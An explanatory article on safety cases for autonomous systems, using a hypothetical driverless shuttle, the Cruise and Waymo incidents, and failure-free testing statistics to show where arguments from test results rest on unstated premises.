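# Inductive reasoning and completeness in safety cases for autonomous systems

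## What is a safety case, and where does it rely on induction?

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The system's developer writes it. An assessor, who may work for a regulator or an independent firm, then examines and challenges it, usually before the system enters service. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft have produced safety cases for decades, and developers of driverless vehicles now do too. Many engineers prefer the wider term "assurance case", which also covers arguments of the same form about security or other properties.

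A safety case is usually defined in the words of a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which says that the argument and evidence together should make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" (cited in Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*). UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous vehicles, has almost the same definition (Wagner and Carlan, 2024, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*), and neither standard requires a system to be free of risk. In the car industry, safety means the absence of *unreasonable* risk. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition for automated vehicles.

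### Where the practice came from

Early safety law specified what manufacturers had to build. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives the example of Hartley Colliery, where in 1862 a broken pumping beam blocked the only shaft and 204 miners suffocated. British law afterwards required at least two outlets from every seam. A rule like this prevents the same accident from happening again, but it is little help with a system unlike earlier ones.

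In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens recommended that the law set goals and that whoever creates a risk be responsible for controlling it. A regulator who sets only goals needs a way to judge whether a company has met them, and the safety case provides one. Accidents pushed industries to adopt it. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea. HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts the deaths at 167 and traces the 1992 offshore safety case regulations to the public inquiry that followed. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade. It is hard to tell how much of that fall safety cases caused, and Sujan and colleagues cite critics who find little evidence that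 the method works as a regulatory tool.

Safety cases did not at first include an explicit argument. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor design in which computers ran more of the plant, including the emergency shutdown, and they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative documents of the time. According to Rushby, they solved this by requiring an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. For years engineers wrote these arguments in continuous prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid complained in 1995 that the prose often contained a convincing argument, but readers had to dig it out. The structured notations of the 1990s were a response to this problem.

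The safety case is becoming a legal requirement for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety-case approach at its core. The regulation is not yet in force everywhere that might apply it. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives the states that belong to the 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails under that agreement if more than a fifth of them do.

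### Claims, argument steps and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument steps. A claim is a statement about the system or its environment that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of a measurement, observation or analysis, such as a test log or an inspection report. An argument step is a single inference from evidence or lower-level claims (subclaims) to the claim they support. Together, the steps usually form a tree, with the overall safety claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

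Two notations for drawing such trees are widely used. The consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), and researchers at the University of York began developing the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. GSN uses a rectangle for a claim (a "goal"), a parallelogram for a description of the argument step (a "strategy"), and a circle for a reference to evidence (a "solution"). CAE has equivalents. Rushby finds that the notations differ slightly in appearance (the shapes and the direction of the arrows) and more in how people use them. CAE users write more about why each step holds, while GSN users put more emphasis on the overall structure. In a set of argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list five standard CAE steps, including splitting a claim into parts and replacing a vague claim with a more precise one. Each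 step can have a side claim, which states what must hold for the step to work.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) states that a GSN diagram records an argument someone asserts, and that drawing the diagram does not establish that the argument is true.

### Deductive and inductive steps

In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if every bus in a fleet has a working speed limiter and bus 12 belongs to the fleet, then bus 12 has a working speed limiter.

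In an inductive step, the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, a safety case might argue that two engineers reviewed the limiter's software and found no fault, so the software has no fault. The premise is a good reason to believe the conclusion, but both engineers may have missed a fault.

Safety cases mix deductive and inductive steps (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025), and the inductive steps tend to dominate. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) calls safety arguments "mostly inductive" and traces the notations used to write them to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance*, Rushby (2017) explains why a complete safety case cannot be a proof: components fail at random, engineers have imperfect knowledge of the world and even of their own design,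 and their tools and reasoning may contain mistakes. Rushby would still limit inductive steps to the bottom of the argument tree, where evidence is introduced, but other specialists dispute this proposal.

The word "inductive" causes trouble here because writers on safety cases use it in two ways. In the broad use it covers any step that falls short of proof, including the software review above. In the narrow use, familiar from science, it means passing from observed cases to a general rule: an inspector finds working limiters on 40 buses and concludes that all 200 buses in the fleet have them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) follows something close to the narrow use. It places inductive and statistical reasoning beside reasoning to the best explanation and reasoning by analogy, both of which would count as inductive in the broad use. (Mathematical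 induction, a method of proof about numbers, is a different thing again and is deductive.)

"Inductive step" can refer to the whole family, and "generalisation from tests" to the step from results in tested situations to a claim about untested ones. Separate names are useful because the reasons for doubt differ. Doubts about the software review concern how competent the reviewers were and what they looked at, while doubts about the inspector's conclusion concern how many buses the inspector saw and whether those 40 were the newest in the fleet.

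### Why driverless systems lean on generalisation

Developers of conventional safety-critical software can check much of their work without generalising from tests. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. The implied argument's top claim is that the finished code does what the requirements state. The developer writes down the requirements, refines them into designs and then code, and checks each level against the one above. These checks include tests, reviews and, in some cases, mathematical proof that the code matches its specification.

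A system that recognises pedestrians by machine learning does not fit this scheme well. Developers train a network on labelled examples because nobody can write a full specification of which camera images contain a pedestrian. "Detect every pedestrian" is clear to a human reader, but it does not translate into a condition on pixel values that an engineer could check the network against. Better proof tools do not solve this problem, since a proof needs a precise statement to prove. The developer can still verify the parts that do have a specification, such as a speed limiter, but much of the evidence for pedestrian recognition has to come from trials. In the template that Bloomfield and colleagues give for a machine-learning sensor, confidence comes partly from real and simulated trials and partly from how the developer built the component, including the adequacy of the training data. Those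 data are a sample of the situations the sensor will meet, so the question of generalisation arises again.

The environment adds a second difficulty. Loba and colleagues describe public roads as an "open context", which nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex, is unpredictable, or changes. Developers narrow the problem by fixing an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day, in which the system is designed to work. Wagner and Carlan therefore tie the top claim of their template to the operational design domain. A narrower domain leaves fewer situations to argue about, but the domain is still open. A developer can name every street on a route and may still not foresee what people will do there, or how a street will change after a school opens on it.

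Wagner and Carlan conclude that it is unrealistic to demand conclusive proof, before deployment, that a driverless vehicle has met its risk target. That seems right for any target that depends on how the public behaves, so the generalisation from tests is the part of the safety argument that most needs examination.

### A shuttle that must yield to pedestrians

As an example, a hypothetical driverless shuttle runs on a fixed route through a town at up to 30 km/h, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., and never in snow. Those limits are its operational design domain. The developer claims that the shuttle fails to yield in fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrian encounters. An encounter is any occasion when a person on foot crosses the shuttle's path or is about to. In testing, the developer recorded 30,000 encounters without a failure.

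As a tree, read from the top down, the argument looks like this:

- Claim: the shuttle yields to pedestrians reliably enough to enter service in its operational design domain.
  - *Deductive step, from two subclaims:*
  - Subclaim: any failure rate below 1 in 10,000 encounters is reliable enough.
  - Subclaim: in service, the shuttle will fail to yield in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters.
    - ***Inductive step: generalisation from tests***
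    - Subclaim: the shuttle yielded in all 30,000 test encounters.
      - Evidence: test logs and video recordings.

The top step is deductive, so an assessor who disputes the conclusion has to reject one of the two subclaims. The threshold is open to challenge. If the shuttle met 200 pedestrians a day, a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would mean one failure to yield every 50 days on average. Whether a town should accept that depends on how often such failures cause collisions and how severe those collisions are. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the new UN rules require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, but a developer would still have to turn that standard into a number for this route.

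The marked step is an inference from the shuttle's performance in tests to its performance in service. The premise could be true and the conclusion false. For example, the developer may have run most of the tests in summer, and the shuttle may be worse at detecting people in dark coats on a wet December evening. The amount of testing also matters, because a shuttle with an unacceptable failure rate can still pass a short series of tests by luck.

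The step from the logs to "the shuttle yielded in all 30,000 test encounters" is also inductive in the broad sense, because a recording fault could have hidden a failure. But that subclaim is about past events, so a second team could largely settle it by reviewing the video, which they couldn't do for a claim about how the shuttle will behave in future encounters.

### Two kinds of completeness

Suppose the developer lists the ways pedestrians can come into the shuttle's path: they use the marked crossings, step out between parked vans, run after a ball, or walk in the road to get round roadworks. The list omits a person who has fallen and is lying in the road. It is incomplete because the developer has not identified a relevant situation.

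Now suppose the list is perfect, but the developer replaced the braking software after the first 20,000 test encounters. The conclusion then also needs the premise that results from the old software still hold for the new. If the developer neither states nor supports that premise, the argument is incomplete, and searching for more kinds of pedestrian won't reveal the gap. An argument is complete only if the developer has stated and supported every premise the conclusion needs and answered every known reason for doubt.

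A safety case that argues from a list of hazards depends on the premise that the list is complete. The Safety-Critical Systems Club illustrates Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) with an argument that a system is safe because its developer has eliminated all hazards, and attaches to it the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified". GSN defines an assumption as a statement that the developer deliberately leaves without support. A diagram can therefore follow every rule of the notation without giving any support for the completeness of its hazard list. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) proposes a stricter practice for vehicle security, in which each level of the argument includes an explicit claim that it covers all the relevant claims and only those. This gives the developer a specific claim to defend, although its reliability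 depends on how well they searched for the relevant claims.

A developer can also meet the standard for the argument and still miss an item on the list. The shuttle's developer might use a recognised method of hazard analysis, document it well and answer every objection the assessor raises, without anyone thinking of the person lying in the road. Once somebody does, the argument becomes incomplete as well, because it leaves a known doubt unanswered.

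In practice, omissions are often less subtle than this. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, about a year after contractors completed a long safety case for the type. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, recalled a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe and said the safety case had "missed obvious risks".

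## What must be true for test results to carry over to real use?

The shuttle's developer reasons from 30,000 test encounters without a failure to a low failure rate in service. In the tree above, that step has only one premise, the test record. The conclusion depends on at least six more, and the developer has written down none of them:

- The tests resemble real use, both in the kinds of encounter they include and in how often each kind occurs.
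- The method of judging a pass or a failure is sound. Software that records a pass whenever nobody gets hurt will overlook a shuttle that failed to yield to someone who jumped clear.
- The developer tested the same version that will carry passengers.
- If some encounters took place in simulation, the simulation matches reality in every respect that affects the result.
- The results are independent enough to count separately. Encounters with the same 50 commuters at one crossing tell the developer less than the same number spread over many people and places.
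- After the tests, neither the shuttle nor the town changes in a way that matters.

Engineers can often predict how a simpler machine will behave in conditions they haven't tested, because they know how it works. For example, a beam that has held ten tonnes will hold five. Engineers can't assume the same of a neural network, which may recognise a pedestrian at 40 metres and miss the same person at 30. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) identifies this as one of the main challenges of testing autonomous systems, warning that black-box software and AI components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios".

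### Side claims and the five argument blocks

A hidden premise becomes a side claim once the developer writes it down next to the argument step that depends on it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) discusses steps that go through a list, such as components or hazards, and then conclude something about the whole system. Such a step needs a complete list. It also needs evidence that a property shown for the parts holds for the whole, which is easier to forget. A shuttle's brakes and steering might each work safely alone, yet the vehicle might still skid when it brakes in a bend.

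Some side claims are necessary for a statement to mean anything. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of x/y, which makes sense only if y is not zero. Similarly, the shuttle has no measured failure rate in fog if the tests included no fog.

An analysis of real safety cases led to the five standard steps, or "blocks", that Bloomfield and colleagues use in their templates. Each can be applied to the shuttle, and each brings a typical side claim with it:

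- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts. The developer replaces "the shuttle yields along the whole route" with one claim for each street. The side claim is that the streets make up the whole route, junctions included.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, such as a prototype in place of the production shuttle. The side claim is that the two are equivalent in every respect that affects yielding.
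- *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim to the evidence that directly supports it, as when test logs support "the shuttle yielded in all 30,000 test encounters". The side claim is that the logs are trustworthy.
- *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise. "Yields reliably" becomes "fails to yield in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters". The side claim is that a shuttle that meets this number really is reliable enough.
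- *Calculation*, which includes proof, derives one value from others, such as a stopping distance from speed, reaction time and braking force. The side claim is that the formula holds in the conditions in question, for example on a wet road.

Side claims are easy to leave out. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit them from their diagrams to save space, but say a real safety case would have to state and justify them.

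### A theory of sound testing

Bloomfield and Rushby show how side claims apply to testing. They imagine a safety case, like some in the nuclear industry, that uses random tests to support a claim about reliability. One step in it concludes that the test process is sound, and it has three subclaims:

- The "oracle", which is the means of deciding whether each test outcome is correct, is sound.
- The test procedure is sound.
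- The tested software is the actual software.

These three do not guarantee the conclusion, because something else might make the tests misleading. The step therefore needs a side claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the test process. Supporting that claim takes work similar to a hazard analysis of the test campaign itself.

An engineer who writes such a step is inventing a theory of sound testing within an argument about something else. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing the theory separately and explicitly, so that testing specialists can review it and other developers can reuse it. A safety case would take its subclaims from the theory and cite it for the side claim. Assessors could compare a developer's list of threats with a published one instead of thinking of every threat themselves. The three subclaims are only an illustration, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect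 a full theory to have more. A theory for driverless vehicles would certainly need to add a subclaim that the tests resemble real use.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case in which the developer validated the oracle extensively on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. The oracle would have done well on the old version whether or not it can correctly judge behavior against the new requirements. They conclude that this seemingly strong evidence has no value for the new version without more information about the oracle and the changes.

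### The shuttle's argument with its side claims

The blocks make it possible to divide the shuttle's single inductive step into three smaller ones and to place each hidden premise where it belongs:

- Subclaim: in service, the shuttle will fail to yield in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters.
  - *Substitution: encounters like those in the tests stand in for encounters in service*
  - Side claim: the tests covered the kinds of encounter that occur in service, in similar proportions.
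  - Side claim: the version in service is the version in the tests.
  - Side claim: simulated encounters had the same outcomes that real ones would have had.
  - Side claim: neither the shuttle nor the route will change in a way that affects yielding.
  - Subclaim: in encounters like those in the tests, the shuttle fails to yield in fewer than 1 in 10,000.
    - *Calculation: from a count of successes to a limit on the failure rate*
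    - Side claim: the results are numerous and independent enough for the calculation.
    - Subclaim: the shuttle yielded in all 30,000 test encounters.
      - *Evidence incorporation*
      - Side claim: the method of judging each encounter is sound.
      - Evidence: test logs and video recordings.

The developer could support the claim about proportions by counting pedestrians along the route at different hours and in different seasons and comparing the counts with the test log. The proportions can determine whether the shuttle meets its target. Suppose it fails to yield once in 20,000 encounters by day and once in 2,000 after dark. If a tenth of encounters happen after dark, the overall rate is about 1 in 10,500, which meets the target. If a fifth do, the rate is about 1 in 7,100, which misses it.

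Evidence about the *kinds* of encounter is harder to get, because a count can only include kinds that somebody has named. The network may also respond to features that no human tester would think to record. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a hypothetical system that has learned, from accidental patterns in its training data, to use shirt colour when predicting whether a person will step into the road. A test plan that did not vary shirt colour would still look complete to its designers.

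The judging method can be tested directly. Reviewers could watch a random sample of the recordings without knowing the software's verdicts. The developer could also stage some failures with a dummy on a closed track and check that the software flags every one. The rules must specify in advance how to count an encounter in which an onboard safety attendant pressed the brake.

To show that the tested version matches the one in use, the developer needs records that identify the software, sensors and maps in every test and in every vehicle that enters service. The developer should also log how the encounters were spread over days, places and people, so that their independence can be checked. An analyst could then repeat the calculation with each day's encounters treated as a group and see how much the result weakens.

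No test can show that the town will stay the same. The developer can support this side claim only with a procedure in which someone watches for changes, such as a new school or a diverted footpath, and the shuttle stops running on the affected stretch until the developer has examined the change.

Even with good evidence for all of these side claims, the substitution would still be inductive, because tests and service may differ in a way nobody has listed. For example, people might step out more cautiously in front of a shuttle with an attendant in the front seat than in front of an empty one. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the developer mark such a gap with a placeholder, a side claim that amounts to "something missing here". If this claim were true, the step would be deductive, but no evidence supports it, so it stays in the diagram as a reminder. An assessor can see from it where the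 gap is, but not how large. Bloomfield and Rushby intend the placeholder for early stages of development, since they want every reasoning step to become deductive in the end.

### How far simulation can stand in for the road

Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a machine-learned sensor gives a worked example of an argument that combines real and simulated tests. Its top claim is that the sensor meets its requirements for recognising objects. The way the developer built the sensor can justify an initial degree of belief in this claim, which the trials then strengthen or weaken. A side claim has to justify combining this initial belief with the trial results in this way, and Bloomfield and colleagues call it "extremely important and technically challenging".

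The developer also has to list the sources of doubt about the trials. Another side claim defends that list with operating experience, an analysis of how the tests could fail, and workshops with experts. Much of the doubt depends on which parts of a trial are real. Bloomfield and colleagues compare four forms:

| Form of trial | Strengths | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated surroundings, simulated sensor | Cheap, quick and repeatable; possible early in development; can stage accidents without danger | Sensor input may be unrealistic; no effects of bumps, wet surfaces or temperature unless someone models them; needs a lot of computing power; the network may behave differently in real life |
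| Simulated surroundings, real hardware | Repeatable; can stage accidents at little or no risk; tests the actual hardware | Some input may still be unrealistic; the vehicle does not actually move; users may behave unnaturally or feel sick |
| Test track, real hardware | Real input, including surprises; low risk to the public | Less control over conditions; results much harder to repeat; faults harder to trace |
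| Real-world trial, real hardware | Real input, including surprises | No control over conditions; more risk to the public; results hard to repeat; faults hard to trace |

A developer can repeat a simulated near-miss a thousand times, but the results carry over to real use only if the simulation is accurate. Real-world trials don't require that assumption, though the developer has to wait for a near-miss to happen.

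The shuttle's developer can support the side claim about simulation by running the same encounters on a test track and in the simulator. For example, it could send a dummy in dark clothing across the track 200 times at dusk, reproduce each crossing in the simulator, and compare the distances at which the shuttle first detects the dummy. If the simulated shuttle typically detects it at 40 metres and the real one at 25, passing simulated tests at dusk is weak evidence of how the shuttle will perform on the road. If the distances agree, the developer has evidence that the simulator is reliable for that type of crossing at dusk with dark clothing, but not for heavy rain.

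Bloomfield and colleagues pair each source of doubt with possible remedies. If a simulation may not be realistic enough, they suggest using several simulations with different levels of detail and running focused trials on the difficult aspects. If trials may have missed critical situations, they suggest injecting faults based on known incidents and deliberately sampling rare cases. Their other sources of doubt include flawed test equipment, too little data, performance measures that don't capture safety, and conditions that change over time. They don't list dependence between test results, which can considerably weaken the evidence from a large set of trials.

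Different kinds of evidence are also hard to combine because they come in different units. A benchmark may measure the share of objects that a network detects in single images, while the shuttle's argument depends on the share of encounters in which the shuttle fails to yield. A network that misses one person in ten might miss each person in one image out of ten and detect them in the next, or it might miss the same tenth of people in every image. The benchmark score could be the same in both cases, but the danger would be very different. Bloomfield and colleagues consider comparing and combining such measures a key challenge and do not resolve it.

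### Faulty arguments from testing and past use

In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), Kane, Black and Koopman collected mistakes they had seen in real safety arguments, mainly for autonomous ground vehicles. Most of those about testing and past use come from relying on one of the hidden premises without checking it.

*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), an excerpt from the same paper, points out that even with a perfect simulator, developers must still decide which situations to simulate. They often include rare situations far more often than these occur on the road. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but the share of simulated runs that fail then no longer estimates the failure rate in service. Developers also still have to find out which rare events exist. According to Kane and colleagues, simulation doesn't reduce the number of road miles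 this takes, although ordinary cars with human drivers can drive many of them.

A related mistake is to run the same set of simulations, fix whatever fails, and repeat until everything passes. Passing then shows only that the system is free of the faults those simulations can find. Software testers call this the "pesticide paradox", by analogy with insects that survive a pesticide used repeatedly.

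Road testing can follow what aerospace engineers call "fly-fix-fly", in which developers operate the system, fix each problem that appears, and carry on. This can improve a system, but Kane and colleagues reject it as an argument for safety when the developer counts all the miles driven along the way as evidence. Miles driven before the last safety-relevant change were driven by a different version of the system. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so a developer who relies on road testing alone would have to reset the mileage count to zero after every repair. And if developers may disregard every failure they believe they have fixed, no number of failures can count against the system.

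Fly-fix-fly works especially badly when a system has many rare faults. If a system has 10,000 faults and each causes a failure once in 100 million miles, together they cause a failure about every 10,000 miles. If the developer finds and fixes 100 of them, 99% of the failures remain.

Every vehicle in a fleet has the same software faults, and some unusual conditions reach many vehicles at once. Kane and colleagues mention blizzards, clock changes, and Halloween and Mardi Gras costumes. Failures can therefore be correlated, although arguments from road testing also tend to treat them as random and independent. A fault that costumes trigger might never appear in eleven months of testing and then affect the whole fleet in one evening. That would undermine any plan to fix problems after the first incident and before the second.

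Records of human driving have a different gap, which Kane and colleagues call the "human filter". People avoid some situations without thinking about it, so those situations hardly appear in the data. For example, if an emergency braking system works poorly in tight curves but human drivers habitually slow down there, years of records may contain no sign of the problem. A driverless vehicle that takes the same curves faster would be exposed to that problem. Accident statistics have the same limitation, because a vehicle could handle every situation in which people often crash and still fail in situations that people find easy.

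Engineers who make a "proven in use" argument claim that a component is safe to use again because it has run for a very long time with few failures. This argument depends on the new use resembling the old one. Kane and colleagues cite the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996. Its engineers had reused a navigation system from Ariane 4 because of the system's record. To avoid having to qualify the system again, they left in a software function that Ariane 5 did not need, and that function contributed to the failure.

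The argument also assumes that somebody recorded the failures. In *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), Kane and colleagues explain why people often don't. When a backup catches a fault, nothing bad happens and few people report it. The record then looks clean, and someone may propose removing the backup. Kane and colleagues see elements of this in the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. For driverless vehicles, the backup is often a safety driver. If the shuttle's attendant braked 12 times during the tests and each time was logged as a precaution, a record of 30,000 encounters without a failure would describe the shuttle and the attendant together, and would be poor evidence for running the shuttle without the attendant.

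Kane and colleagues also warn against treating a software change as "small". A single wrong line can cause a catastrophe, so the share of the code that changed is a poor guide to how much of the old evidence still applies. That depends on how the changed part interacts with the rest.

### Two premises that failed on public roads

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped. Almost at once it started to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

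The engineering firm Exponent investigated, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's analysis with a California regulator. Exponent traced the second movement to the software that detects collisions. This software used an object's last tracked position to determine where an impact had occurred. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its laser sensors detected little more than a raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull out of traffic after a side collision. A map error contributed by keeping the car from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) takes this as a reminder that a system can be dangerous without being broken, if its design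 cannot cope with a situation it meets.

The premise that failed here was that the tests resembled real use in kind. This is an inference, because the published reports do not list the tests Cruise ran before the crash, but it has good support. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the problem as one that could arise after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in front of the car. Once Cruise searched its driving data and simulated comparable collisions, it identified the conditions for a recurrence in about three weeks and developed an update that would have kept the car still. Koopman also notes that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. He argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

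More driving would probably not have exposed the problem in time. The crash caused the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of Cruise's driving. Cruise estimated that a collision of this type, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the highest rate in that range, a fleet with this flaw would be more likely than not to drive five million miles without such a collision.

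Waymo's recall over school buses involved a different premise. US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused this behaviour before a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and direct the car to move on.

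The false premise was that the system had not changed. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July, according to Government Technology, but none of those miles involved the August release. They were therefore evidence about an earlier version than the one on the road in October. The case also illustrates the warning about "small" changes, since a change to one part of the software made an older, previously harmless part cause problems. The tests of the new release may also have been inadequate, but the recall report does not describe them.

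Waymo noticed the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, but recognised the pattern only later. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The update did not end the incidents. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board has not yet determined the cause, but whatever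 it is, the incident shows that the "version" in the shuttle's side claim has to cover more than software. If the shuttle can ask a person for help, then the people who answer, their training and the video they see are part of the system, and tests that leave them out are testing a different system.

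## How much can testing without failures show?

Even if every side claim about the shuttle's tests is true, a shuttle with a high failure rate can pass them by luck. Elementary probability gives the chance of this happening.

### The bound from a clean record

Let p be the probability that the shuttle fails to yield in a single encounter. If encounters are independent, the probability that it yields in all of n encounters is (1 − p)^n. A shuttle that fails on average once in 1,000 encounters has about a one in ten trillion chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. The chance is about 5% if it fails once in 10,000, and about 74% if it fails once in 100,000.

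By convention, engineers reject any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value of p at which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 30,000 failure-free encounters, the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, which meets the shuttle's target with no margin.

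Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the shuttle meets its target, because that chance also depends on what the assessor knew before the tests.

The developer can be fairly sure of passing only if the shuttle is much better than its target. A shuttle that fails once in 30,000 encounters is three times better than required, but it would still fail at least once in 63% of such test campaigns. The developer can plan for this by deciding in advance to allow one failure. The 3 in the formula then becomes about 4.7, and the campaign grows from 30,000 encounters to about 47,000.

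Dependence between results weakens the bound. If the 30,000 encounters fell into 3,000 groups of ten, and the shuttle always passed or failed a whole group together, the developer would have only 3,000 separate results and a bound of 1 in 1,000. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), even a small doubt about independence eventually undermines confidence in the bound if testing continues without failures, whereas confidence can approach certainty if some failures occur. This is because a very long run without failures fits both a reliable system and an unreliable one whose failures come in rare, long bursts, while a few isolated failures are evidence against such bursts.

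### Too few tests at night

Now suppose that the tests do not match service. The developer ran 600 of the 30,000 test encounters at night and 29,400 by day, but 20% of encounters in service happen at night. The failure rate in service is then

0.2 × (night rate) + 0.8 × (day rate)

A shuttle that never fails by day but fails once in 200 encounters at night would be certain to pass the daytime tests. It would pass 600 night tests with probability (1 − 1/200)^600, or about 5%, so the developer cannot rule it out at 95% confidence. If 20% of encounters in service happen at night, it would fail in 0.2 × 1/200 of all encounters, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the target. With 200 pedestrians a day, it would fail to yield once every five days instead of once every fifty.

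No other combination of day and night rates gives a worse result without becoming too unlikely to pass. To have at least a 5% chance of a clean record, a shuttle must satisfy, approximately,

600 × (night rate) + 29,400 × (day rate) ≤ 3

In the worst case, all the failures happen at night, when they are hardest to detect relative to the harm they do. Night accounts for a fifth of real encounters but only a fiftieth of the tests, so the bound for the whole service is 1 in 1,000.

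To reach an overall bound of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs at least 6,000 failure-free encounters at night and 24,000 by day, in line with how often each kind really occurs. It is 5,400 short at night, and its 5,400 extra daytime tests do not improve the bound.

The same reasoning applies to a kind of encounter that the tests left out entirely. The developer cannot rule out that the shuttle fails every time in such an encounter. If one real encounter in 1,000 is of that kind, the bound for the whole service can't be better than 1 in 1,000, however many other encounters the shuttle passes. (Estimating how common such unseen kinds are is a separate problem.)

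### Limits from aviation and road safety

Under the 3/n rule, testing is a practical way to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but much lower rates are very hard to demonstrate. Some aircraft software must fail less than once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that through operation without failures alone would take three billion hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Breaking the software into parts and combining their failure rates does not avoid the problem, because the combination depends on assumptions, such as that separately written programs fail independently, and confirming those would take just as much testing.

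Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of this kind prompted their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In that paper, they asked how much a period of operation should raise an assessor's existing confidence. Strigini summarises the answer for commercial aircraft in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers: the flying feasible before certification "added almost nothing" to what one could claim without it.

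In the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock made the same kind of calculation for cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless vehicle is no worse, a developer would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

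Injuries and ordinary crashes are so much more common than deaths that a few million miles without any would be enough to bound their rates, although no real fleet will drive that far without a crash. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

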